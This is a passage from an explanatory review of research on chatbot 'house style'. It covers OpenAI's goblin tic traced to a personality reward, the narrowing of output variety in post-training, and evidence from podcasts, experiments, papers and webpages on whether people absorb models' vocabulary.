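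We also can't tell from this result whether the raters' nationality matters, because the study had no comparison group from Europe or North America. Juzek and Ward offer two other explanations. Raters tend to be young, and nearly all of the overused words were already becoming more common before chatbots, so the raters may have been ahead of a trend. Alternatively, people paid to skim unfamiliar text may take impressive vocabulary as a sign of quality, wherever they live.

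### OpenAI's goblins

Outside researchers have to guess at the rewards used to train a commercial model, but OpenAI can inspect its own, and *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced one verbal tic to a particular reward. In November 2025, soon after the launch of GPT-5.1, OpenAI began checking for verbal tics because users had complained that the model was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to count those words too. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, but this didn't seem alarming at the time.

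With GPT-5.4 the creatures became much more common, usually in metaphors. A second investigation found most of them in responses from Nerdy, one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy came with an instruction to be "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". It produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so goblins came up about 78 times as often in Nerdy responses as in the same number of other responses.

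The part of the instruction that OpenAI has published calls for playful language but doesn't mention creatures. OpenAI therefore looked at the reinforcement learning, comparing answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it gave higher scores to the answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

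Unlike typicality bias, a reward like this can make a rare phrase common, as long as the model sometimes produces the phrase and can be rewarded for it. If one answer in 1,000 mentions a goblin, then in the idealised formula, with β at 0.1, a bonus of 0.47 for goblins would raise the share to about one in ten.

The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instruction, but during training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without the instruction. The same internal numbers produce both kinds of answer, so a change that training makes for one can carry over to the other.

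Dierking and colleagues found a similar spread with opinions. They trained models on multiple-choice questions to favour one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism over collectivism. The models then took that side on subjects left out of the training, and when answering in their own words. Copies of the same models trained to favour the opposite side shifted towards that side instead. This is causal evidence that narrow training can have broad effects, though on viewpoints rather than vocabulary.

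OpenAI also describes a loop that could carry a tic from one model to the next. A reward for playfulness favours some answers that happen to contain a goblin, and the model starts to mention goblins more often. Developers then reuse some of its answers as SFT examples, and the next round of training makes goblins even more likely. When OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

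OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and creature mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. It also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI resorted to a written instruction to suppress them in Codex, its coding tool.

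The evidence that the Nerdy reward caused the model to favour creature words is strong but circumstantial. OpenAI doesn't report repeating the same training without the reward, which would have been the decisive test. The fall in March shows only that the Nerdy instruction had been leading the model to mention creatures, and OpenAI gives no figures for a model trained on the filtered data. OpenAI also doesn't explain why a reward for playfulness favoured goblins in particular.

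### Learning from examples

SFT may matter more than Juzek and Ward assumed. Zhang and colleagues measured how varied a model's poems were at each stage of the training of Tulu 3, a family of models whose developers published the intermediate versions. The base model scored 45.4%, the version after SFT 20.8%, and the version after preference training 10.8%. About 70% of the loss therefore came before preference training, so typicality bias in preference data can't explain it. Some of the early loss is harmless, since a base model's poems may vary partly because it doesn't reliably follow the request.

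Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested what the SFT examples contribute. They trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on about 950 general examples, plus 30 metaphors that showed it the form "X is a Y". None of the metaphors dealt with the five test topics, which were time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. The model still settled on a favourite comparison for every topic except hope. The examples hadn't supplied these favourites, so they presumably came from the base model.

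Fortier and colleagues then trained new copies with one extra metaphor per topic. When the extra metaphor used the comparison the model already favoured, that comparison appeared in 48% to 92% of its answers. When it used the sixth most common comparison, the figure was 1% to 12%. Deliberately odd metaphors, such as "Time is a sandwich", had no effect, and 48% of the metaphors about time still compared it to a river.

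Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can amplify a model's existing favourite phrases but can't introduce new ones. Their follow-up weakens the second claim, because the model picked up the odd metaphor for time once the training data contained five to seven copies of it. A model that repeats itself can easily produce that many copies, which would help to explain why GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins even though it never had the Nerdy personality.

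They also got base models to converge on the same metaphors without further training. Given a plain sentence to complete, Llama's base model compared time to anything from a rubber band to a worm. When the text began with "Sure! Happy to help", like a chatbot's reply, 87% of its metaphors compared time to a river. With the same opening, the base versions of OLMo 3 and Qwen3 mostly compared time to a thief. A base model seems to contain an assistant's stock answers among many others, and a hint that an assistant is speaking is enough to make it produce them.

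These are experiments, so they can show cause. But they cover only one kind of request, and the training experiments trained one small model on far fewer examples than a company would use.

The choice of examples also seems to affect how much variety a model loses. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tracks three versions of the open model Olmo 3 on 15 kinds of task. The Think version learned from about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models. The Instruct version learned from a broader mixture, much of it written by various GPT models. The RL-Zero version skipped SFT and preference training and went straight to reinforcement learning on tasks such as maths and code.

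| Version | Change in variety at SFT | Change at preference training | Change at reinforcement learning | Share of the base model's variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7% | 93% |

Reinforcement learning evidently doesn't have to narrow a model much, and its effect depends on what it rewards. The table is also consistent with the idea that examples from only two models narrow the output more than examples from many sources do. But the comparison doesn't isolate the number of sources, because Instruct began as a copy of Think after SFT and the two versions differ in other ways too. Judges also tended to like the more varied models' stories less. They preferred stories by Think and Instruct to the base model's more than 97% of the time, and stories by RL-Zero only about half the time.

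The table shows variety of meaning. Karouzos and colleagues found that the range of words and short phrases stayed stable or grew while the range of meanings shrank. This need not contradict the evidence of tics. A phrase that appears once in each of 16 answers to one request would barely affect a measure of their vocabulary, but a reader who saw it every day would notice it at once.

Some training examples come from another company's model, as in Moonshot's alleged distillation of Claude. A web essay, *Generative AI mode collapse*, argues that even models without RLHF end up sounding like ChatGPT, because developers use ChatGPT to write, rewrite and rate their training data. The essay doesn't test this claim, but Olmo 3's training data includes GPT-written examples, so the practice does exist.

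### The chat template

Chatbot software wraps the user's words in a fixed template, with markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Post-training uses the same template throughout. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five models the same requests with and without the template. Answers were more varied without it in 41 of 45 comparisons. On one set of stories, removing the template doubled Llama 3's variety score, from 0.19 to 0.38. Raising the temperature increased variety in both conditions, but by less with the template.

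Yun and colleagues also tested which parts of the template mattered. Replacing its markers with meaningless ones made little difference, and even plain "user" and "assistant" labels kept variety low. Since the format changed but the model didn't, the format must have caused the difference in variety. Like "Sure! Happy to help", it probably cues habits that the model learned elsewhere. The template therefore affects when the house style appears, but it can't explain why the style includes "delve" or goblins.

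Leaving the template out of training does not reliably fix the problem either. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on bare instructions and report that its output was about as varied as that of a normally trained model used without the template. This is roughly true on one story task, where the new model scored 0.53 and the normally trained model scored 0.55 without the template and 0.42 with the full template. On the other two tasks, the new model scored 0.40 and 0.39, closer to the normally trained model's scores with the full template (0.36 and 0.38) than to its scores without it (0.47 and 0.46).

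### Context, objectives and scale

Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, concludes that post-training doesn't cause the style. He counted 24 features, including headings, bullet points, semicolons and "delve into", in essays by 13 models, and compared the rates with those in large samples of the kind of text that models learn from. Model size made no clear difference. His evidence on post-training is a comparison of four base models with their post-trained versions, which found no statistically significant difference in any pair.

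Four pairs are too few to show that base and post-trained versions don't differ in overuse. In three of them, the post-trained version's average overuse was more than double the base version's, but the test was too weak to rule out chance.

Mahapatra's more useful alternative explanation is that some of the apparent overuse may come from the genre. The models were writing explanatory essays, which contain more headings and phrases like "in conclusion" than the mixed documents in the comparison text. Genre may also account for some of the overuse that Paech and colleagues found when they compared words in fiction with general English. But it can't explain the rise of "nuanced" in Juzek and Ward's study, because both versions of the model were continuing the same abstracts.

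One of his figures suggests that some tics exist before post-training. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B used "delve into" about 178 times as often as the comparison text. But that text came from the Pile, a collection that predates ChatGPT, while Llama 3.1 was trained on newer text that may already have included chatbot prose.

Mahapatra tested the training objective itself by training four copies of a small model from scratch. Three of them received a bonus of varying strength for spreading probability across more tokens. This is causal evidence that the objective affects style, but the effect had no consistent direction. In the second column, a value of 1 means the model used the features as often as the comparison text did. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

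| Strength of the bonus | Average rate of the features | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 48 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 54 |
| 1 | 2.16 | 239 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 787 |

Mahapatra recommends the strongest bonus because it gave the most varied phrasing, but the model trained with it had a perplexity of 787, which means it had become very bad at predicting language. The version with no bonus used the features less than the comparison text on average, so the experiment had little overuse to reduce. All four copies were the same size, so the subtitle's claim that training objectives matter more than scale rests on the lack of a clear trend among 13 models that differ in much besides size.

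## Do people absorb a chatbot's wording, and what does that mean for learners?

Words that a model favours can appear in human texts even if no one has absorbed them. If a scientist asks ChatGPT to polish an abstract and it adds "delve", the word appears under the scientist's name, even if the scientist would never use it unaided. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, found that words a GPT-4.1 model favours had become more common in news writing in 26 of 34 languages, but counts like this can't show whether writers absorbed the words or copied them from a model's output.

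Unscripted speech is better evidence because speakers can't paste in sentences and have to use words from their own vocabulary.

### The podcast study

*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) searched talks and podcasts for words that ChatGPT uses especially often. The July 2026 version covers podcasts up to April 2026 and adds an experiment.

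Yakura and colleagues started with 1.4 million English-language podcast episodes. To remove monologues, they used software to check a ten-minute stretch from the middle of each episode for at least two speakers and four exchanges. A scripted interview can pass that test, so three listeners rated 399 episodes for signs of unplanned speech, such as fillers, repetitions and self-corrections. The researchers trained a classifier on these ratings, and it was right about 90% of the time on episodes held back from training. The two filters left 824,634 episodes, or 737,083 hours of talk.

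To find out which words ChatGPT favours, they took human-written scientific abstracts and asked three GPT models to polish, improve or clarify them. Each word's GPT score compares the abstracts before and after:

GPT score = ln(odds of the word after editing) − ln(odds of the word before editing)

The odds are the share of abstracts that contain the word divided by the share that don't. If a word appears in 1 abstract in 1,000 before editing and in 50 in 1,000 afterwards, its odds rise from 0.001 to 0.053 and its score is about 4. Nobody knows what mixture of models and prompts the public used, so Yakura and colleagues calculated each score under 1,000 random mixtures and took the median. "Delve" had the highest score, above 4, followed by "underscore", "comprehend" and "bolster".

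In a simple comparison of speech before and after ChatGPT, an existing trend could look like an effect of ChatGPT. Yakura and colleagues therefore built a synthetic control for each word, an estimate of how often people would have used it if ChatGPT had never come out. For "delve" in science and technology podcasts, the method has five steps.

1. Calculate the share of episodes that contain "delve" in each month of the six years before the release.
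2. List other words as candidates, but drop the 20 closest to "delve" in meaning and any that GPT models noticeably add or remove. If people began to say "delve" instead of "explore", "explore" would become rarer, and a control that included it would exaggerate the rise.
3. Keep the 100 candidates whose use over those six years was most like that of "delve".
4. Give the candidates weights that add up to one, chosen so that their weighted average follows "delve" as closely as possible before the release.
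5. Continue the same weighted average after the release and compare it with what people said.

The resulting control is mostly "arc" (24%), "dose" (20%), "convey" (16%), "trauma" (12%) and "Mars" (11%). These words are unrelated in meaning to "delve" and are useful only because their combined use had followed that of "delve" for six years.

Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, use of "delve" was about 44% above its control. To test whether chance could explain the gap, Yakura and colleagues repeated the procedure for each of the 100 candidate words. None departed from its own control as sharply as "delve" did, which gives a p-value of 1 in 101. The rise remained when they removed the ten shows that used "delve" most. Other ways of choosing and weighting the control words gave p-values between 0.01 and 0.09, so the result depends somewhat on these choices.

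Other words moved in the same direction. Of the 3,535 words tested, 36 were in the top 1% by GPT score, and 28 of those rose relative to their controls after the release. Thirteen of the increases and two of the eight decreases were clear, but the other 21 changes could be noise. On average, the 36 words gained about 7% a year relative to their controls, or 11% after 18 months. Yakura and colleagues also report that the typical word peaked at about 50% above its control, but this overstates the usual gap because a peak is the highest point on a bumpy curve.

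Yakura and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT might simply favour words that were already becoming fashionable. They chose 28 false release dates, all early enough for the following 18 months to end before the real release, and measured how use of the 36 words changed after each one. The average change was close to zero, so whatever caused the later change began to affect these words at about the time ChatGPT appeared.

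### Where "delve" didn't rise, and where it fell

The effect was uneven, and for "delve" it didn't last. The table shows the gap between "delve" and its control, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Podcasts | Months 13–18 after release | November 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% (+22% to +63%) | −15% (−35% to +8%) |
| Education | +32% (−5% to +75%) | −11% (−40% to +31%) |
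| Business | +31% (0% to +67%) | −30% (−50% to +3%) |
| Sports | −7% (−40% to +41%) | −38% (−68% to +13%) |
| Broad sample of all categories | +9% (−15% to +32%) | −35% (−57% to −7%) |

Only science and technology podcasts show a clear early rise. Sports podcasts show none, although the interval is too wide to rule one out. The broad sample is the best guide to podcasts in general, and its 9% figure could easily be noise. Yakura and colleagues' claim that people have taken up ChatGPT's vocabulary "at a population scale" goes further than the evidence in this table.

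By the winter of 2025–26, "delve" had fallen below its control in every row, but the interval excludes zero only in the broad sample. This is odd because that sample had shown no clear rise earlier. Perhaps people who had never taken up the word began to avoid it too. Or the control may have become unreliable, since by then it was projecting more than three years beyond the period it was fitted to.

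Three other words, "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", were still more frequent than their controls in science and technology podcasts at the end of the study period.

The fall of "delve" has two main explanations, and both may be right. One is that newer models stopped adding it. In Yakura and colleagues' tests on arXiv abstracts, editing by GPT-3.5 Turbo multiplied the odds of "delve" by about 380, compared with 100 for GPT-4 Turbo, 40 for GPT-4o and 0.7 for GPT-5. GPT-5 therefore removed the word more often than it added it. ChatGPT's free users moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o in May 2024, and the gap in the podcasts peaked around then.

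The other explanation is that people learned which words ChatGPT overuses and began to avoid them. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, tracked words in the abstracts of 1.3 million arXiv papers. "Delve", "intricate" and several other words began to fall in April 2024, just after researchers had published lists of words ChatGPT overuses and before GPT-4o came out. "Significant", which ChatGPT also overuses, kept rising. It had appeared on a less widely cited list, and it is too common to reveal that someone used ChatGPT. Geng and Trotta conclude that scientists were still using the models but had started to remove the words that might reveal it. Fortune (2025) likewise reported that many academics consciously avoid words associated with AI.

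The timing in abstracts favours awareness as the explanation, but this may not apply to speech, because deleting a word from a draft is easier than not saying it. The best evidence for speech is that "delve" fell while "meticulous" and "boast" stayed up. GPT-5 no longer overuses most of the early signature words, so if changes in the models were the whole explanation, all of them should have faded. "Delve" was also falling for about a year before GPT-5 came out, while models still overused it. A weaker preference for the word in the models should have returned its use in speech to the old level and no lower. Awareness fits better, although "meticulous" was also on one of the published lists. People may drop a word only when it becomes notorious, not when it is merely documented.

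If awareness is the explanation, people can drop the verbal tics they know about. Any lasting influence would then come from ordinary words such as "significant", which people don't think to avoid and whose increased use is hardest to trace to a chatbot.

### Replications and weaknesses

Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, came closest to a replication and found partial support for the earlier result. They collected 22.1 million words from 17 conversational science and technology podcasts, half from before 2022 and half from after. Of the 34 words on their list of words that models favour, 20 occurred in the podcasts. Fourteen of these became more common and six rarer. The average increase was about 23%, clearly more than chance would explain, while synonyms of the listed words hardly changed in frequency.

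"Delve" rose by 47%, close to Yakura and colleagues' figure, but the increase was not statistically significant. It went from 2.9 to 4.3 uses per million words, or from roughly 30 uses in one half of the data to 50 in the other. At 150 words a minute, that is one extra "delve" in about 80 hours of talk. No listener would notice a change that small, though statistical tests can detect it with enough data.

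The two studies disagree on other words. "Crucial" rose in Yakura and colleagues' analysis, where it is one of the 12 words with the clearest changes, but fell significantly, by 25%, in Anderson and colleagues' data. "Groundbreaking" also rose in the first study and fell in the second. The measures differ, since Yakura and colleagues counted episodes that contain a word and compared them with a control, whereas Anderson and colleagues counted every use and had no control. Anderson and colleagues' study is also smaller and sensitive to individual shows. It included equal numbers of early and late episodes of each podcast, but Lex Fridman's episodes became so much longer that their share of the words grew from 21% to 31%. If he and his guests say "crucial" less than other people do, that alone would lower the count.

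Prepared talks show similar increases, but they are weaker evidence because speakers may have written them with a chatbot's help. In *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024) found more words typical of language models in talks at machine-learning conferences. Yakura and colleagues found a rise in "delve" in 360,445 academic talks on YouTube.

The same problem may affect the podcasts. Yakura and colleagues filtered episodes using a stretch from the middle of each, but their 737,083 hours average 54 minutes per episode, so the word counts appear to cover whole episodes, including any scripted introduction. A host might get a line like "Today we delve into the science of sleep" from ChatGPT. At the rate Anderson and colleagues found before 2022, "delve" would occur in only about one 54-minute episode in 43. A 44% rise would then mean one more episode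 in every hundred containing the word, so very few such introductions could produce it. Counting words only in the middle of each episode would show whether scripted introductions affect the result.

Neither study recorded whether the speakers used chatbots, so neither could check whether heavy users' wording changed more than other people's. Fortune reports the linguist Emily Bender's point that people who never use AI also encounter its wording, which would complicate that comparison. Anderson and colleagues leave the cause open and say that settling it would take a long study of individual speakers, with records of the model text each one had encountered. Juzek, one of Anderson's co-authors, told the Reuters Institute that "causality is really hard to show" and that ordinary language change remains a possible explanation. Yakura and colleagues' controls make ordinary change a less likely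 explanation for the group of words as a whole, but they can't rule it out for any particular word.

Both studies also give some reason to doubt that absorbing new words makes speech narrower. Yakura and colleagues found no decline in the use of words that ChatGPT avoids. In Anderson and colleagues' data, 42 of the synonyms became more common and 45 became rarer, about what one would expect if there were no effect. At least in these podcasts, speakers seem to have added the models' words without dropping many others. They could still become more alike by all adding the same words.

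### An experiment with synonyms

Random assignment can show that a chatbot's choice of word changes a particular person's, which podcasts can't show. In April 2026, Yakura and colleagues had 496 people play a guessing game with a chatbot. The player saw six pictures and asked questions to work out which one the chatbot was looking at. Hidden instructions made the chatbot use only one of two everyday synonyms, such as "mug" but never "cup", or "repair" but never "fix". After each of 12 rounds, the player described the correct picture aloud.

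Each player's chatbot used one of two synonyms, such as "cup" or "mug", chosen at random, so any difference in the words' popularity cancels out. Players used a word in 61% of cases when their chatbot had used it, and in 17% when the chatbot had used its synonym.

They then spent three minutes on sums and pattern puzzles before describing new pictures, with no chatbot present. The figures were now 58% and 23%. Finally, they saw pictures of the objects, actions and qualities from the game and chose the word they preferred for each. They picked the chatbot's word 63% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. Only 15 of the 496 had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

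The three-minute break rules out the simplest explanation, that players were repeating a word they had just encountered. The pictures were new, so players also can't just have been repeating their earlier descriptions. But the delay is far too short to show whether the preference would last until the next day, let alone become a habit. Yakura and colleagues interpret the result as entrenchment, the strengthening of a word in long-term memory through repetition, but acknowledge that a single session captures only an early signal.

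Players may have kept using the words because of the task. They gave their later descriptions for an imagined person who would play the same game, and people who play a game together commonly settle on names for things. Someone who says "mug" to a future player may just be using the game's word for it. The effect was much smaller in the final choice, which is closer to a personal preference.

The experiment also tested only words that people already knew and needed, since any description of the picture had to call the mug something. Most of a house style is optional, such as calling a library "a testament to the power of community". *Mind the Style* (2026) comes closer to testing optional words. It had participants talk to one of two versions of a chatbot, one of which used more positive words, and found no clear evidence that they picked those words up. This is weak evidence, because subtle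 effects are easy to miss, but it suggests that people may copy a chatbot's name for an object more readily than its flourishes.

People also copy one another's words, and in real conversations they copy ChatGPT's about as much. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) measured how much more likely people were to use a word when the other side's last message contained it. For common nouns in English, the increase was 14 percentage points for people talking to ChatGPT and 10 to 13 points for people talking to each other. For function words such as pronouns and articles, it was about 3 points with ChatGPT and 2 to 4 between people. These results differ from evidence cited in a review, *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), that people match a partner's vocabulary more closely when they believe the partner is a computer.

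ChatGPT copied its users far more than they copied it, with an increase of 44 points for nouns. Some of this matching comes from sharing a subject, because two parties discussing a recipe will both mention the sauce. That is also true of the human conversations, so the comparison is still useful. On this evidence, a chatbot influences people's language more through the number of people who talk to it than through an unusually strong effect on each user. Blevins's ChatGPT data come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and they don't show what users said after the chat ended.

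### Why learners might be different

The speakers in these studies were mostly adults who had used English for decades. Learners know less English to compare with a chatbot's wording, and research on language learning suggests why that could matter.

In a 2002 review that Yakura and colleagues cite, the linguist Nick Ellis argued that learners keep track of how often they meet sounds, words and phrases, largely without trying. A learner comes to treat "make a mistake" as normal, rather than "do a mistake", because people say it far more often.

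Joan Bybee, another linguist whose work on repetition Anderson and colleagues cite, distinguishes token frequency from type frequency. Token frequency is how often someone meets a particular form. Someone who reads "plays a vital role" 40 times will come to produce it fluently, as a single chunk. Type frequency is how many different words someone meets in the same pattern. A learner who has also read "plays a small part", "played no part" and "has a role in" learns which words can change and what changes with them, and can then use the pattern to say something new.

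A house style repeats the same phrases often and has little variety, as Massaro's phrase counts showed. That repetition could suit someone in a first year of English quite well, because people need to meet a word many times before they remember it. Books for beginners limit their vocabulary for the same reason. The repetition is more of a concern for learners who are past that stage and still get most of their English from one source.

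How much a tic distorts a person's sense of what is normal depends on how much of their English comes from models. If a share *s* of it does, and the models use a phrase *r* times as often as people, then:

rate in everything the person has read ÷ human rate = (1 − *s*) + *s* × *r*

One model in Paech and colleagues' comparison used "It's not X, it's Y" 6.3 times as often as people did. If a native speaker reads English for 30 years and then gets a tenth of their reading from that model for two more, the model has supplied 0.6% of the total, assuming the same amount of reading each year. That speaker has met the phrase only 3% more often than someone who reads no model text. A learner who started two years ago and got half of their English from the model has met it 3.7 times as often. The learner therefore has no reason to think the phrase unusual, even though it sounds like a chatbot to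 the native speaker.

Yakura, whose first language isn't English, told an interviewer in a piece published by Worldcrunch that he began the research because he had noticed himself starting to use "delve" in both writing and speech, which embarrassed him a little. His experience shows that a fluent, attentive learner can pick up a verbal habit without noticing at first, but it doesn't show that learners in general do.

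Native speakers may drop a word like "delve" once it becomes a joke, but a learner in another country may not have heard the joke. Yakura and colleagues warn that such words could come to suggest low skill or careless use of AI, so that learners lose credibility for using vocabulary meant to make them sound fluent. But AI tools also make it easier for people to write in a language they haven't mastered. The Reuters Institute notes that non-native speakers can now share research papers more widely in English, and for many of them this benefit may far outweigh the harm of a few odd phrases.

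The mirroring that Blevins measured could also limit the words a learner sees. A chatbot that repeats its user's nouns is easy to understand, but a learner who always writes "problem" may seldom read "snag" or "setback". Blevins didn't study learners, so this is a guess.

### Evidence from learners

*The Crutch or the Ceiling?* (2026) compares essays that students of English wrote with the help of older and newer models. The essays written with newer models had a more varied vocabulary, especially among students with high marks. That is at odds with the simple claim that models narrow people's vocabulary, but it describes what a student and a model can produce together, and a student could hand in a richly worded essay and remember none of the words. The comparison also measures variety within each essay, so it would not show whether a whole class's essays had grown richer in the same way.

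The Schneier on Security essay cites a study of voice assistants in which children became curt with people because they had practised giving orders to a machine, not because they copied the assistant's wording. If chatbots have a similar effect, what people type may shape their language as much as what they read.

Neither of these sources shows whether a learner's unaided language narrows over months or years. A study could test this by assigning whole classes at random, because classmates pick up words from one another. For a school year, one group of classes would read texts by many human authors, a second would read texts by a single human author, and a third would read texts by a single model writing in its usual style. All the texts would cover the same subjects at the same level of difficulty. Students would speak and write without help at the start and end of the year and again some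 months later, and the researchers would record any chatbots the students used outside class.

The group with a single human author is essential because textbooks have house styles too, and a class that learns from one series for years may end up sounding like it. If the second and third groups narrowed equally, the problem would be relying on one source, and the remedy would be more varied reading, whether or not a machine wrote some of it. If only the third group narrowed, the problem would be specific to the model's prose.

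Absorption and narrowing would need separate measures. Students have absorbed the model's wording if they use the model's characteristic phrases more than the other groups do. Their wording has narrowed if two of them describing the same picture choose the same words more often than two students in another group do. Students could easily absorb the model's wording without this narrowing, as the podcasts suggest.

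Recording the students and counting tics would turn up too few examples. "Delve" occurs about three times per million words, so 1,000 students who each spoke 2,000 words would say it about six times in total, and a 44% rise would add fewer than three more uses. The researchers would have to prompt students to choose a wording, as Yakura and colleagues did with their pictures. They would also need to test optional phrases as well as names for things, with a delay of months instead of three minutes.

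## Does help from a model make people's writing more alike?

When people paste a chatbot's sentences into their emails, essays and papers, they also bring in its house style. Counts of marker words, which models are known to favour, leave little doubt that this happens. It is harder to tell whether different people's writing has become more alike as a result.

### Marker words in papers and on the web

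Scientific abstracts provided the first large-scale evidence. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study of millions of biomedical abstracts in which a small set of words became much more common in 2023 and 2024. Another study, of more than a million papers, estimated that by late 2024 up to 22% of computer science papers showed signs of a model's editing. Because abstracts are short and heavily edited, Kosch and colleagues counted words in 14,262 full papers from CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction. The papers cover every year the conference took place from 1982 to 2026.

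Eleven of the 17 marker words that an earlier study had found in abstracts were more than twice as common in 2024 as in 2021 and 2022, while five ordinary connecting words had stayed level or become rarer. "Delve" rose about ninefold, from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, compared with a rise of 44% in science podcasts. By 2026 it had fallen to 0.06, but "underscore" had risen from 0.12 in 2022 to 0.83 in 2024 and 1.23 in 2026. Papers that never mentioned language models had almost the same increases in 2024 as papers that did, so quotations from chatbots can't explain the increases.

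The web shows a similar change. In a study for the Pew Research Center, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran about 490,000 English-language webpages through a program that detects AI writing. The program flagged 10% of the pages in a July 2026 sample. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, the share was 35%, according to Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports*. The program also flagged about 1% of .com pages collected in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so false alarms probably account for only a small part of the 10%.

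Bestvater and colleagues also counted some well-known tics of AI writing on pages published since ChatGPT's release. Their list of AI vocabulary includes "delve" and "tapestry", but also ordinary words such as "key" and "significant".

| Uses per 10,000 words | First half of 2023 | Second half of 2023 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Em dashes | 5.8 | 4.2 | 11.2 |
| Oxford commas | 34.0 | 42.6 | 55.5 |
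| AI vocabulary | 11.9 | 21.4 | 26.0 |
| "It's not just X, it's Y" | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.4 |

AI vocabulary has reportedly more than doubled since 2023, but the size of the increase depends on which half of 2023 is used as the baseline. Measured from the second half, it rose by 21%. The first half is an unreliable baseline because it can include only pages that were at most a few months old.

### Pasted text or changed habits?

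These counts cannot show whether people's unaided writing has changed. For example, "it's not just X, it's Y" rose from 0.87 to 2.36 uses per 10,000 words. If human writers still used it 0.87 times in 2026 and models wrote 35% of the words on newer pages, models would need to use it about 5.9 times as often as people to produce the observed rate. That is plausible, since Paech and colleagues found ratios of up to 6.3 in fiction. Pasted text could therefore account for the whole increase. A smaller share of model text, combined with some imitation by human writers, could produce the same rate.

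A decline in the use of a marker word is as ambiguous in writing as it was in speech. Kosch and colleagues attribute the decline to newer models rather than to authors' caution, because some marker words became less common and others didn't. But cautious authors who avoided only some of the words could have produced the same pattern.

### Forty-four years of CHI papers

Authors' habits can change without making their papers more alike, since papers that all contain "underscore" can differ in every other way. Kosch and colleagues therefore also measured variety, and concluded that CHI papers had mostly not become more uniform. Between 2021–2023 and 2024–2026, a standard measure of vocabulary variety rose by 18.9%, and sentence lengths varied as much as before.

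However, both figures describe variety within a paper, and papers can each gain variety while becoming more alike.

Kosch and colleagues also used one measure that compares papers with each other. They repeatedly drew 25 papers at random from each year, took the first 2,000 words of each, and calculated what share of the four-word sequences appeared in at least two papers. The share averaged 0.39% from 2009 to 2020, rose to between 0.42% and 0.45% in the years 2021 to 2025, and returned to 0.39% in 2026. The increase was small and began with papers submitted in September 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. But the measure would miss most single-word tics, and it counts a phrase shared by two papers the same as one shared by twenty.

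The papers did become denser. Authors increasingly wrote phrases like "user interface adaptation" instead of "adaptation of the user interface". Clark and colleagues found that recent models string nouns together in a similar way. Kosch and colleagues date the start of the change to 2021 or 2022 and conclude that models sped it up but didn't start it. The average word grew from 5.3 letters in 2020 to 5.4 in 2023 and 5.8 by 2026, so most of the growth came once authors had chatbots. But over the same period CHI more than doubled in size and replaced its page limit with a word limit, and new authors and a new format could also have changed the prose.

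### Before and after ChatGPT

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of homogenisation, by the team whose opinion article argued that models make expression more uniform. The paper, which Nature Human Behaviour published in August 2026, reports three studies of more than 880,000 texts from seven datasets. The first study begins with 318,490 stories from Reddit, 379,583 articles from the local news site Patch, and the abstracts of 80,238 computer science papers from arXiv.

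Sourati and colleagues scored each text for writing complexity and calculated the variance of the scores for each month. Four of the score's five components measure how varied or repetitive the vocabulary is, and the fifth measures the distance between grammatically linked words. A fall in variance means that the texts have become more similar in complexity. They may still have few phrases in common, so this is at best indirect evidence about a shared house style.

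In all three collections, variance began to fall, or fell faster, after ChatGPT's release. Among the arXiv abstracts, it was already falling, and the decline became nearly three times as fast. Among the Reddit stories, it had no clear trend before the release but clearly declined afterwards. Variance at Patch dropped abruptly at the release and then declined slightly, with a p-value of 0.049 for the change in trend.

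The abrupt drop is hard to attribute to chatbots, because people took them up gradually. Something else may have changed at Patch at about the same time, such as its mix of contributors. A before-and-after comparison can establish that the trend changed, but it can't rule out other causes that arose at the same time. The podcast study dealt with this by building a synthetic control for each word, but Sourati and colleagues had no equivalent.

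They tested whether the share of AI-written texts in past months helped to predict later variance, beyond what past variance predicted. It did for arXiv (p = 0.036) and Reddit (p = 0.002) but not for Patch (p = 0.114). This is a Granger causality test, which only tests prediction, so two trends with a common cause can pass it. The Reddit result is also fragile, because the statistical model behind it fits 41 coefficients to 62 months of data.

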